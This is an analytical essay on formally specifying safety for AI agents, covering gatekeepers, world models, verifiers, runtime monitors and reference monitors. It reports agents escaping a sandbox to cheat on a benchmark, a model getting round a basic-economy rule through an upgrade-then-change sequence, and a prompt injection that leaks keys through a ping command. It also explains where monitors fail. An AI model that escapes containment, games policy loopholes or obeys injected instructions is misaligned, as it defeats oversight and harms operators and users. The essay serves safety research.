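# Can safety be formally specified for the open-ended actions of general AI agents?

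## What a gatekeeper checks and where the specification gap arises

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, now usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The model reads a request, calls a tool (a database query, a payment, an email), reads the result and chooses again. Nobody writes down the steps in advance, which makes agents useful but also hard to vouch for. When an agent goes wrong, it can delete files or send money to the wrong account, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into production systems to cheat.

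Developers mostly look for such failures by testing the agent on many examples, and they patch what goes wrong. Tests never cover every input, so some researchers also want a gatekeeper, a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action or plan and blocks any that fails to meet a safety specification. This specification is a precise statement, in a formal language such as logic or program code, of which actions or outcomes are acceptable. Railways have used the same principle since the nineteenth century, with interlocking mechanisms that physically prevent a signaller from setting conflicting routes.

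It is easy to define when two trains are on the same stretch of track. Much of what a general agent does, such as writing messages, changing software and dealing with people, is harder to specify because whether an act does harm depends on what it means to the people affected. The dispute is over whether anyone can write a formal specification for such acts, and how useful a gatekeeper is if nobody can.

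### An airline agent as a test case

An airline's customer-service agent is a simple enough example to examine in detail. It can read bookings, cancel them, refund the fare and write to customers. AI developers already test models on a simulated version. *τ-bench* (2024) puts one model in the role of the airline's agent and has a second play the customer, and *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps the scenario. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which reuses it, lists fourteen tools for working on bookings. Six of them make changes, which include booking, cancelling, altering the flights, passengers or baggage on a reservation, and sending compensation certificates. One passes the customer to a human colleague, and the others look things up or do calculations. In the benchmark, a refund follows from a cancellation and goes back to the original payment method within five to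 seven business days.

The agent's instructions include the airline's rules as a policy in ordinary English. The policy in *τ-bench* includes a warning that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so if the agent misreads them and calls the cancellation tool when it shouldn't, the cancellation will still go through. A gatekeeper would sit between the tool call and the booking database, where this check is missing.

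### World model, safety specification and verifier

The best-known plan for such a gatekeeper comes from David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who published the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. It describes a family of approaches with a common architecture, and it divides the gatekeeper's work among three components:

- A world model describes mathematically what an action may cause.
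- A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the action meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The verifier needs a world model because people care about the outcomes of an agent's outputs, and the outputs alone don't show them. A call to the cancellation tool, for example, is a short string of characters. To find out whether it strands a passenger in Denver, the verifier needs a model of what the call does to the reservation, the seat and the money. This model is separate from any model of the world the agent may have inside it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, stressed in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?* that people set the specification relative to the external model and that the verifier's proofs are also relative to it.

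The specification is also less ambitious than its name may suggest. In a later reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann explains that it will often only define which states of the world the system must not enter, for one particular use, and leave the description of good performance to a separate document. Engineers call the combined task a reach-avoid problem. The airline agent should reach a state in which it has dealt with the customer's request without entering, say, any state in which it has cancelled a trip already under way.

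Suppose the agent proposes to cancel a reservation. The verifier gets the possible results from the world model: the reservation disappears, the airline releases the seats, and a certain sum goes back to a certain card. It then tries to prove that the specification forbids none of these results. If it succeeds, the gatekeeper lets the call through to the database. Otherwise, the gatekeeper blocks the call, and the agent has to try something else or hand the customer to a human. A failed proof does not show that the action is harmful, because the verifier may simply have been unable to settle the question.

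### What the guarantee asserts

Write a for the proposed action and M(a) for the set of probability distributions over future events that the world model allows if the agent takes it. M(a) is a set, and not one distribution, because the model may leave some matters open without putting odds on them. Write S for the courses of events that the specification accepts over some stretch of time. The verifier then certifies that

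P(outcome outside S) ≤ ε, for every P in M(a),

where ε is a small number that somebody has chosen as tolerable. With ε at zero, this is an absolute proof that the action cannot break the specification in the model.

If the proof is correct, the statement is certain, but it is about M and S. It applies to the airline only if the true distribution of events is one of those in M(a). Engineers routinely work with such conditions. In The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann gives the example of bridges. She recounts that in the 1870s about a quarter of them collapsed within ten years, while today an engineer can guarantee that the chance of collapse over ten years is below one in a million, on the condition that nobody loads the bridge with more than three tons.

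An AI guarantee has more conditions than that. The verifier must be free of errors, the action that runs must be the one it checked, and the guarantee holds only for the period that S covers. The 2024 paper treats this time limit as a design choice. One can deploy a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds.

In her reply to critics, Ammann argues that we can be confident the truth lies somewhere in M(a) by drawing on a distinction from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. A safety guarantee needs soundness but not completeness. In her example, a model implies only that a temperature will stay below 50. That doesn't determine the actual temperature, but it is enough to prove that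 a part which fails at 60 will survive.

A sound over-approximation is a model that includes everything that could really happen, and possibly more. Whatever is safe in such a model is also safe in reality. Suppose partner airlines report late, so the airline's database marks each flight on a reservation as flown, not flown or unknown. A modeller who wants soundness treats "unknown" as "possibly flown", and the gatekeeper then blocks every cancellation that involves such a flight, including some that would have been proper. Over-approximation usually blocks some proper actions in this way, and if the model has to include too much, the gatekeeper blocks every action.

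A model can also be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. This simplification was accurate enough for the robot to win matches against people, but Ammann notes that its error had no certified limit. For cases like this, she proposes a runtime monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious backup when they diverge. This helps when the monitor can detect the divergence before damage occurs.

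### Eight levels of specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 0 means no specification. At level 2, a black-box model, one whose workings nobody can audit, interprets a specification written in natural language. At level 4, the specification is written in logic, but neural networks supply some of its components. A level 7 specification completely encodes what humans want.

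The airline's policy would sit at level 2 if a second language model checked each action against it. A level 4 version might contain the formula "if a message is a threat, do not send it", with a trained network classifying which messages are threats. A proof could cover the logic around the network but not the network's classifications.

The proponents are not aiming for Level 7. Ammann describes the programme as safety engineering and says it does not try to capture human preferences in full. She is also dissatisfied with the lower end of the scale. She criticises Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model against a written list of principles, because it is unclear how the list translates into what the model will tend to do. An explicit specification at least lets different people read the same rule and object to it. The argument is therefore mostly about the middle of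 the scale, and about how much of a rule's meaning can be written into the formula instead of being left to a model's judgment.

### Three places where a guarantee can fail

Let A be the set of outcomes that the airline would in fact accept, as opposed to S, the set that its specification accepts. Elementary probability gives

P(outside A) ≤ P(outside S) + P(inside S but outside A).

The verifier bounds the first term on the right. The second term is the harmful side of the specification gap, which is the difference between what a formal specification permits and what the people who wanted it would accept. The harmful side consists of outcomes that the specification permits but the airline would not accept. The harmless-looking side consists of outcomes that the airline would accept but the specification forbids, and forbidding them loses the airline some business. Proofs cannot reduce the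 second term because they take S as given.

**From intention to specification.** The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* forbids changes to basic economy flights. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model kept finding ways around this rule. The policy allows cabin upgrades and allows flight changes in higher cabins, so in some runs the model upgraded the customer and then changed the flights, with the option of downgrading afterwards. In other runs it cancelled the reservation and booked a new one on the dates the customer wanted. The model seems to have acted out of something like sympathy; one of the simulated customers had to travel after a death in the family. Each step followed the letter of the policy, so a gatekeeper enforcing a faithful translation of it would have allowed every step.

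Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped once the policy stated that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification. But that wording depends on a reader who can recognise a disguised modification. A formal rule has to define when a cancellation plus a new booking counts as a change, including whether the passenger and route must be the same and whether the two steps must happen within an hour or a week of each other. A narrow definition leaves a workaround open, but widening it blocks customers whose plans really did fall through.

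Krentsel and colleagues call this mismatch the requirement gap, and argue that in an open and changing setting nobody can certify that it is closed. People judge a concrete case more readily than they state the rule behind it, and they find out what they want as they go. A manager may not see the need for human approval until the agent has processed its first four-figure refund. *Intent Formalization* (2026) adds that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. The airline test suggests how hard this is even on a small scale. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original *τ-bench* airline set reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some are only wrong answer keys, but others are ambiguous descriptions or contradictions with the policy, even though the designers had every reason to get the rules straight.

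Under the *τ-bench* policy, an economy customer who wants to cancel after the first 24 hours, and whose flight the airline has not cancelled, may do so only with travel insurance and only if "the condition is met". The policy text in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) refers to health or weather reasons. The intention is clear, and the health rule could be written exactly as "allow cancellation if the passenger is ill". But a gatekeeper has access only to tool calls, database records and messages, such as one in which the customer typed "I have the flu". Its builder must therefore replace "is ill" with "has claimed to be ill", which changes the airline's rule.

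Better instruments can narrow this gap, but more in some cases than in others. A weather data feed would settle most of the weather cases, while illness would require a doctor's note and some trust in the doctor. *τ²-Bench* contains a subtler example. Its policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A program can check the record for the "yes", but the record doesn't show whether the customer understood the details.

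**From world model to world.** If the modeller did not know about the partner airlines that report late, the world model treats the database as accurate. When a passenger is in the air on the first leg of a return trip and the database still lists that leg as not flown, the verifier correctly proves, within the model, that the cancellation breaks no rule. Krentsel and colleagues give an example from data storage: a proof that a system survives crashes may assume that the disk saves data permanently on command, and some disks don't. A sound over-approximation would have covered either case, but only if somebody had thought to include it. Modellers have to argue from evidence that the model is sound with respect to the real world, because a proof inside the model cannot establish this.

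A formal proof can still close what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, where a checker accepts behaviour that violates the written requirements in circumstances the model includes. They separate this gap from both of their outer gaps. Ordinary test suites routinely leave it open, but engineers have produced proofs that close it for substantial systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4.

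### Two rules for the same agent

How much this matters depends heavily on the rule. For example, the rule "never cancel a reservation on which a flight has been flown" applies to only one tool. It is close to the wording in *τ-bench*, where the agent must hand such customers to a human. When the agent calls the tool on a reservation, the gatekeeper looks up each flight in it and allows the call only if every flight has the status "not flown". This check takes a few lines of code. The airline's staff would agree on how the rule applies in nearly every case, and the database holds the relevant fact. The remaining worry is whether the database is up to date, which an engineer can measure.

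The rule "never mislead a customer" applies to every message the agent writes. Checking it involves what the message states and leaves out, what this customer already believes, what they will conclude, and whether the conclusion matters to them. Suppose the agent tells a basic economy passenger that the airline does not allow changes to the ticket. This is true, but it leaves out that a paid upgrade would make the flights changeable. Some people would call that misleading and others would call it following the policy. Judging by the benchmark's grading, the airline wanted the plain refusal. So the rule is hard to specify even before anyone builds a world model. The world model is also hard to build, because it would have to describe how people form beliefs. A modeller can easily make it sound by allowing that a customer might conclude anything from any message, but then no message is provably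 safe and the agent cannot write to anyone.

The same divide appears in how researchers score these agents. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which adapts the airline task, scores agents by exact comparison. The reservations database must end in exactly the state that the correct actions would produce, and the agent must have told the customer every fact on a list. A language model judges whether the agent complied with the policy, but that judgment does not count toward the score. The list of facts extends the exact check to part of what the agent says, since a program can often check whether a message contains a price or a date. A program cannot check in the same way whether the rest of the message creates a false impression.

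Most real policies mix the two kinds of rule. The airline's policy caps a reservation at five passengers and also tells the agent not to give subjective recommendations. Ammann and her co-author Ben Goldhaber differ slightly on how far the framework can handle the second kind. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that it does not lend itself to a verifiably safe natural-language chatbot, and Goldhaber amended this to "not yet".

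Outside that group, opinion divides roughly three ways. Some think verified gatekeepers work only in domains that people can model well, which don't include language and social life. Others think a specification can govern the action boundary, meaning the tool calls, files, network connections and messages through which an agent affects anything, without capturing what the agent's acts mean. Still others think AI can supply the missing specifications, by translating written policies into formal rules or by learning from examples what words like "misleading" cover.

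## The case that verified gatekeepers work only in well-modelled domains

The people most sceptical of verified gatekeepers mostly like formal verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library with roughly a million users, began the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by denying any hostility to the method. Hatfield-Dodds also attended the workshop that drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and was offered co-authorship, but does not believe the paper's core claims. Andrew Dickson, who wrote the longest written critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), likewise expects proofs to keep improving the software in cars and spacecraft. Both critics doubt that proofs can cover what an AI agent does to people and to the world at large.

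No single critic sets out the whole case, but their points fit together into one argument:

1. A proof is about symbols. It covers the world only as far as the formal model matches the world.
2. The harm a message does depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so the model has to include those people.
3. To prove an action harmless, the verifier has to rule out every indirect effect, including effects on systems that the model does not contain.
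4. A modeller can allow for unknown people and systems by assuming that they might do anything. But then almost any action might lead to harm, and the gatekeeper permits almost nothing.

If all four premises hold, a verified gatekeeper can be both sound and useful only in domains where someone can model everything relevant to the specification. Such domains would include railway junctions but not conversations.

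### Proofs are about symbols

Dickson illustrates the first premise with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the descent itself or a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the total risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

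Hatfield-Dodds's talk distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification meant to ensure them, the implementation, and reality. Something can go wrong between each level and the next. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to see that time spent on threat modelling, which means listing the feared events and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

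The gap exists even when the whole system is software. The blog post *who watches the watchers* reports bugs in a program verified in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The bugs were in a file parser that nobody had proved correct and in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume is correct. A crafted ZIP file of 156 bytes could make the runtime set aside about 23 bytes of memory and then try to read vastly more data into it. The newsletter Computer Things lists other common assumptions in proofs about code, such as a correct compiler, sufficient memory and an outside vendor who doesn't change the format of a response. Some of these assumptions can become false after deployment. For example, if the supplier of an airline's booking system renames a flight status, the gatekeeper's proofs will rely on an outdated description of the database.

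Defenders accept the premise but deny that it counts against their approach in particular. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

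They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps, then the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is equally good in both cases. The bounds differ only because of ε, which somebody has to estimate from experience with the real system.

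This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that testing avoids assumptions. It is weaker against the sceptics, who mostly don't claim to be able to *ensure* anything. An experienced supervisor can judge a draft reply to a bereaved passenger well without being able to write down a model of the passenger, but a verifier needs a written model. All methods depend on assumptions, but formal verification also requires people to state them precisely, and in some domains that is the hard part.

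Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, cites the record of bridge-building. Engineers have precise rules for safe bridges, and a proof checker could certify that an AI's design follows them all. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably bring it down while obeying every rule. Omohundro agrees that current practice would not withstand a powerful adversary and concludes that we need more use of formal proof. Testing checks some of the adversary's possible moves, while a proof can rule out whole regions of them at once. I think this is right for moves that the proof's model includes, but a saboteur would look for the ones it leaves out.

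### The harm of a message depends on its readers

For the second premise, Dickson asks what a developer would need in order to prove that a chatbot's reply cannot serve as misinformation. The recipient might post the reply on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to anyone in the world, so even a developer who could model a human mind wouldn't know which minds to model. Checking that the content is true isn't enough either, because an authentic photograph can mislead people badly when somebody presents it out of context.

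The photograph example supports the conclusion that judging harm from the message alone is impossible, not just difficult. Let h(m, c) be 1 if message m does harm in context c, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the same photograph m is harmless in context c₁ and misleading in context c₂, so that h(m, c₁) = 0 and h(m, c₂) = 1. A rule that depends only on m must either permit the photograph in both contexts or block it in both, so it cannot equal h. A gatekeeper can also look at the conversation so far, but the part of the context that matters here often comes later.

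The airline's agent has the same problem with routine documents. A customer might ask for confirmation of a flight to Denver on 14 March to support an insurance claim, or to convince an employer that they attended a conference they skipped. The agent writes the same true sentence in either case.

The proponents concede much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. They write that formalising it robustly would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts in complicated ways. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about edge cases, although theorists have proposed formal definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues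 find similar problems with the rules that an AI should never lie and should always follow human instructions.

A specification can use a proxy for harm, something easier to measure that usually accompanies it. But a proxy that works in normal conditions may stop working once an agent optimises against it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the airline's gatekeeper blocks any message that contradicts the booking database. This might catch most misleading messages from an agent with no incentive to mislead customers. But an agent trained to reduce refunds could learn to choose true statements that discourage customers from requesting them. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for a system that plans well.

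Ammann explains in her reply to critics that she leaves out chatbots because natural language is so open a domain that formally specifying safety there "seems intractable". She thinks the method best suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics.

### DNA and the cell membrane

Biology might seem as hard to model as language, and critics use it as an example too. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines with provable safety properties, and the 2024 paper includes a bioengineering agent that would verify a bound on the risk of each sequence. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. The most advanced whole-cell simulation he found, from 2022, covered 20 minutes of the life of one deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has an estimated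 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk that such verification would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The proof would show only that the machine making the sequences cannot make any outside the board's approved list.

Ammann's answer is more ambitious and shows what a good over-approximation can do. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect anyone. So one would pair every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the outer membrane of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can help the virus through the membrane, the virus cannot infect a person, whatever happens in the rest of the body. Ammann admits that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies and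 that it is beyond current capabilities.

This makes the problem much smaller, but partly by changing the specification. The new specification covers only whether a virus can enter a cell by its own means, and Dickson had pointed out that a harmful sequence might also get into a cell's DNA through gene editing. Still, being able to rule out cell entry is useful, and it doesn't require simulating a body.

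The approach works because every infection has to pass through one physical barrier, whose chemistry is the same in everybody. Language has no obvious counterpart. Any harm or benefit that a message causes through its reader depends on the message being read, so a rule applied at that point would still have to separate harmful readings from harmless ones, which is the original problem.

### Effects on systems that the model does not contain

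The third premise is about indirect effects. Its clearest example comes from a commenter on Dickson's essay who strongly favours shipping programs with proofs about them. Such a proof can show that a program never overflows its memory buffers or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With more effort, it could show that the program meets a complete description of its intended behaviour. The commenter then asks for a proof that the program will never, through a series of ordinary requests, trigger an unknown bug in an old version of the MySQL database running on somebody's server.

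Engineers know how to prove that a program behaves as intended whatever input it receives. The commenter wants a different kind of proof, that the program won't harm its environment, and this requires the verifier to know every way in which the rest of the world can break. That is hard even in this example, which involves only software, where every component is exact and someone could in principle reproduce the bug.

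The difficulty is partly logical. A proof that an action is harmless has to show that it causes no harm in any environment the agent might be in. If those include every conceivable environment, then for any request the agent might send, there is one where the server crashes on exactly that request. No request is then harmless in every environment, and only an agent that sends nothing is provably safe. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in all possible worlds at the top of their scale for world models. They suggest that this level might be reachable for a system's sensors, but say that it is out of reach for social phenomena.

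Proving anything about an agent that acts requires restricting E, which engineers already do with contracts between components. For example, a server's owner guarantees that no well-formed request will corrupt the data, and the agent's owner guarantees that the agent sends only well-formed requests. Each owner can prove their own guarantee without seeing the other's code. If a well-formed request does corrupt the data, the server's owner has broken the contract.

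Omohundro's programme would in effect extend such guarantees across the world's infrastructure. He wants people to design systems so that proofs about them are feasible, and to harden them until even a malicious AI cannot do harm through them. He thinks no one should expose the public to a system without being able to put provable bounds on its safety. The MySQL example would be much weaker in such a world, because the server would come with its own proof.

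But agents act on today's internet, where the servers most likely to break are old ones whose owners have guaranteed nothing. Omohundro expects us to keep combining proven components in unproven ways for some time, and treats every unproven part as a potential vulnerability. I also don't see how the approach carries over to people, since an airline can't make its customers impossible to mislead in the way a vendor can redesign a database so that no request corrupts it.

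### Rice's theorem and other general results

In 1953 Henry Rice published the standard candidate for a mathematical proof that the verifier's task is impossible. He proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. If a harmful act is added to the end of any harmless program, the combined program does harm if and only if the original one finishes. A perfect detector of harm could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

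The press gave the result a lot of attention. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the argument to Rice's theorem and denies that it rules out systems with verified safety. CSER notes that if the popular summaries were right, they would also count against all of formal verification, an established field.

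I think CSER is right. Rice's theorem applies to a procedure that must answer yes or no correctly about every possible program. A gatekeeper doesn't have to do that, because it can block any action it fails to prove safe. The theorem allows checkers that never approve a harmful program, as long as they sometimes reject a harmless one. Many compilers already work this way when they reject code whose data types they cannot reconcile, including code that would have run without trouble.

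Developers also don't have to accept arbitrary programs. Omohundro gives the example of a search that might run for an unpredictable length of time. If developers add a time limit and a safe fallback, the combination has a provable bound on its running time.

So the theorem implies some loss of usefulness, but doesn't show whether that loss is large or trivial. It also has little to do with the sceptics' main worry. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes an exact definition of harm and shows that no detector can apply it to every program, whereas Dickson's difficulty with the photograph is that nobody has such a definition.

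The more recent *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan, proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. In the paper's definitions, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it is an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human capability.

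The proof uses a program that runs the system to predict whether the program itself will ever stop, then does the opposite of the prediction. Any prediction would be false, so a safe system has to give none. A person who trusts the system can infer this and work out what the program does, solving a problem that the system cannot.

The mathematics is sound, but "safe" here means truthful. An agent could meet that definition and still send authentic photographs to mislead someone, or cancel every booking in the airline's database without saying anything. The safe system cannot answer certain specially constructed questions, but this endangers nobody. A gatekeeper doesn't need to match people at every task, so the result gives the sceptics almost no support. Panigrahy and Sharan say that real deployments may rely on other, more practical notions of safety.

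Omohundro takes the opposite side, arguing from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. Under the theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. To apply it to an airline's agent, somebody must write axioms that describe the airline. If the axioms also fit some other airline where the agent does harm, no proof exists, even though the agent is safe at this one. The theorem therefore guarantees a proof of safety only if somebody has built a good enough model, which the sceptics doubt anyone can do.

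### Models that are cautious about people

Defenders and sceptics disagree mainly about the fourth premise. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which specifies a set H of ways a person might behave. The verifier's bound on harm must hold for all of them.

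A modeller can avoid predicting what people will do by allowing for any action they might take. For example, the model could let a customer press any button on an airline's website, in any order, and the modeller could still prove that no sequence of presses cancels a flight twice. This works well for rules about databases and machinery.

It works badly for rules about the people themselves, because the bound then depends on whichever member of H the action would hurt most. Suppose the agent writes, "Your flight now leaves from gate B12." Most people would walk there, but if H covers everyone who might read the message, it includes a passenger who runs, falls and breaks a wrist. The verifier therefore can't prove the message harmless. It also couldn't prove a message that left out the gate harmless, because somebody would then miss the flight.

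The modeller can make H smaller, for instance by assuming that customers read carefully and don't run in airports. Each assumption lets more messages be proved safe but is false for some customers. If half a percent of customers fall outside H, the proof doesn't apply to about 500 people in 100,000 conversations. A careful airline could measure that share and might find it acceptable, but it would then be relying on a customer survey as much as on a proof.

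In a later comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be feasible without being vacuous. This objection is too strong in general, since the railway and the double cancellation are counterexamples, but it is much more plausible for human psychology. Another commenter, who had done part of a doctorate in program synthesis, asked for a sketch of a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or of a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Ammann's essay contains neither.

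Ammann writes that the approach suits problems less well when they depend on individual people's actions in a way that something like the law of large numbers cannot average out. Modelling people is therefore less of a problem where their actions do average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 5% chance of running a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. If they act independently, total demand averages 100 megawatts, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 megawatts. A grid operator who plans for 105 megawatts of kettle demand is safe for all practical purposes, without modelling any one household.

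The calculation fails if the households stop acting independently. One message from a popular AI assistant suggesting a cup of tea could in principle push demand towards 2,000 megawatts. A grid controller that only opens and closes switches doesn't cause this problem, but an agent that also messages customers might.

### Monitors and backup controllers

The proponents would supplement the world model with a runtime monitor and a more cautious backup system. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee.

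That complaint is fair about the word "guarantee" but less fair about the design. The proof shows that the action is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong, so it is consistent to want both.

Ammann also describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler baseline controller serves as backup. The verifier checks, looking at least two steps ahead, that the system will stay in states from which the baseline controller could bring it back to safety. If the system would leave those states, the baseline takes over. This check is much easier than proving that the advanced controller will stay safe indefinitely, because nobody has to specify everything the advanced controller should do.

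Both devices work only if harm can be detected in time, and the simplex architecture also requires the harm to be reversible. A drone's sensors show when it drifts off course, usually while it can still turn back. If the airline's agent misleads a customer about a refund, the message sent and the state of the database both match the predictions, so the monitor detects no divergence. By the time a complaint arrives, the customer may have bought another ticket, and the baseline controller cannot undo the effect of the message.

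Another of Ammann's proposals addresses manipulation more directly by limiting how much an AI can communicate. Suppose the verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves no room for a hidden message. Where several answers are acceptable, one can cap the information in the choice between them.

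This works for a task such as finding the shortest route through a known network, if there are no ties. Ordinary writing gives the agent far more choice. An email with twenty places where the agent could choose among ten acceptable phrasings has 10²⁰ possible versions, or about 66 bits of choice. The limit also doesn't ensure that the correct answer is good for the reader.

### Whether the method reaches the systems that need it

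In a later comment, Hatfield-Dodds also complains about how advocates argue for the whole programme. They say it is important because current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees, but when they discuss its feasibility, they consider closed, well-understood domains and exclude natural language. Hatfield-Dodds allows that these arguments often come from different people, but still finds the combination frustrating.

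Ammann's essay is partly open to this charge. She intends the approach for AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly, partly because they might model and exploit human psychology. Yet she also considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on individual people's behaviour. The two positions are compatible if people don't converse with such an AI and use only outputs that a verifier can check, such as a power grid schedule. This is roughly what she recommends. She expects each application to be narrow but thinks that many of them could add up to wide coverage, though how much useful work they would cover is a separate question.

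The critics and the defenders also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson grants that it will help with finding proofs, but argues that the bottleneck is modelling and specification. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so he doubts that adding human-level AI workers would soon remove that bottleneck. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for counterexamples while people audit the results. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since this exchange, which supports her view on the speed of verification. This progress does less to answer Dickson, because someone must still decide what "misleading" means before even a better prover can start.

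I think the sceptics are right to doubt that we can prove a message won't harm whoever reads it, and the leading proponents hardly dispute this. The sceptics' argument is much weaker against a specification that doesn't mention harm to readers. For example, a rule against cancelling a booking once any of its flights has been flown needs no model of human psychology, even if the agent that must follow it talks to people all day.

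## The case for specifying the interface instead of the meaning

Omohundro's approved list of DNA sequences is a safety specification that doesn't define danger. If L is the list and x is the requested sequence, the whole specification is x ∈ L, which a simple program can check. The biosafety board that draws up the list still has to judge which sequences are dangerous, but it can do so in advance, one sequence at a time, using whatever biology and argument it needs, and nobody has to turn its judgement into a formula.

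Ammann similarly proposes specifying the states a system must avoid and leaving out human preferences. A power grid operator can forbid any line from carrying more than its rated current without first specifying why people want to avoid blackouts.

Any AI agent can affect the world only through its interface, and everything that crosses that interface has an exact form, such as a tool's name, its arguments, a file path, or a network address. People can therefore write exact rules about which tools the agent may use, in what order, and where information may go afterwards. These rules forbid actions that usually accompany harm or that harm would require, so their value depends on how closely those actions are connected to harm.

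An approved list blocks every harmless sequence the board hasn't reviewed yet. That may be acceptable to a laboratory that can wait a week for a decision. An airline could also approve fifty message templates and let its agent send nothing else, but its customers would then be using something close to a web form. Most proposals for agents instead use rules that cover whole classes of actions.

### Treating the model as an untrusted program

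The fullest statement of this view is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere. Its main comparison is with operating systems, which assume that a program may attempt anything and check each request to open a file or a network connection, without trying to find out whether the program is malicious. The paper proposes treating the AI model inside an agent the same way. If the agent tries to email the customer database to a stranger, the same rule blocks the email whether the agent is following an instruction an attacker planted in a document, has misread its task, or has aims of its own.

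Security engineers call the component that does the checking a reference monitor. It permits or refuses each request by comparing it with a formal policy, which is a safety specification written as rules that a program can evaluate. The monitor needs only the request, a record of what has happened so far, and sometimes a fact from a database, and it doesn't predict what the action will lead to.

A reference monitor is only useful if the system around it follows some older principles of computer security. Least privilege means a component gets only the permissions its task requires, so an agent that answers questions about baggage should have no cancellation tool. Complete mediation means every request passes through the monitor. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor or the policy. Finally, designers have to expect people to approve requests they don't understand and write policies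 that are too permissive.

Permissions alone don't determine what the agent may do with a file after reading it. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data, for example marking a passport number "confidential" or an incoming email "untrusted". Anything the system derives from labelled data inherits the label, and the policy restricts where data with that label may go.

One of the paper's cases shows why the labels matter. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the name of the computer to be tested. Looking up that name would then send the keys to the attacker. The list of commands allowed without approval was exact, but one of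 them could do more than the people who wrote the list realised. A rule that no command may carry data labelled "secret" to the network would have stopped the leak without anyone having to think of ping.

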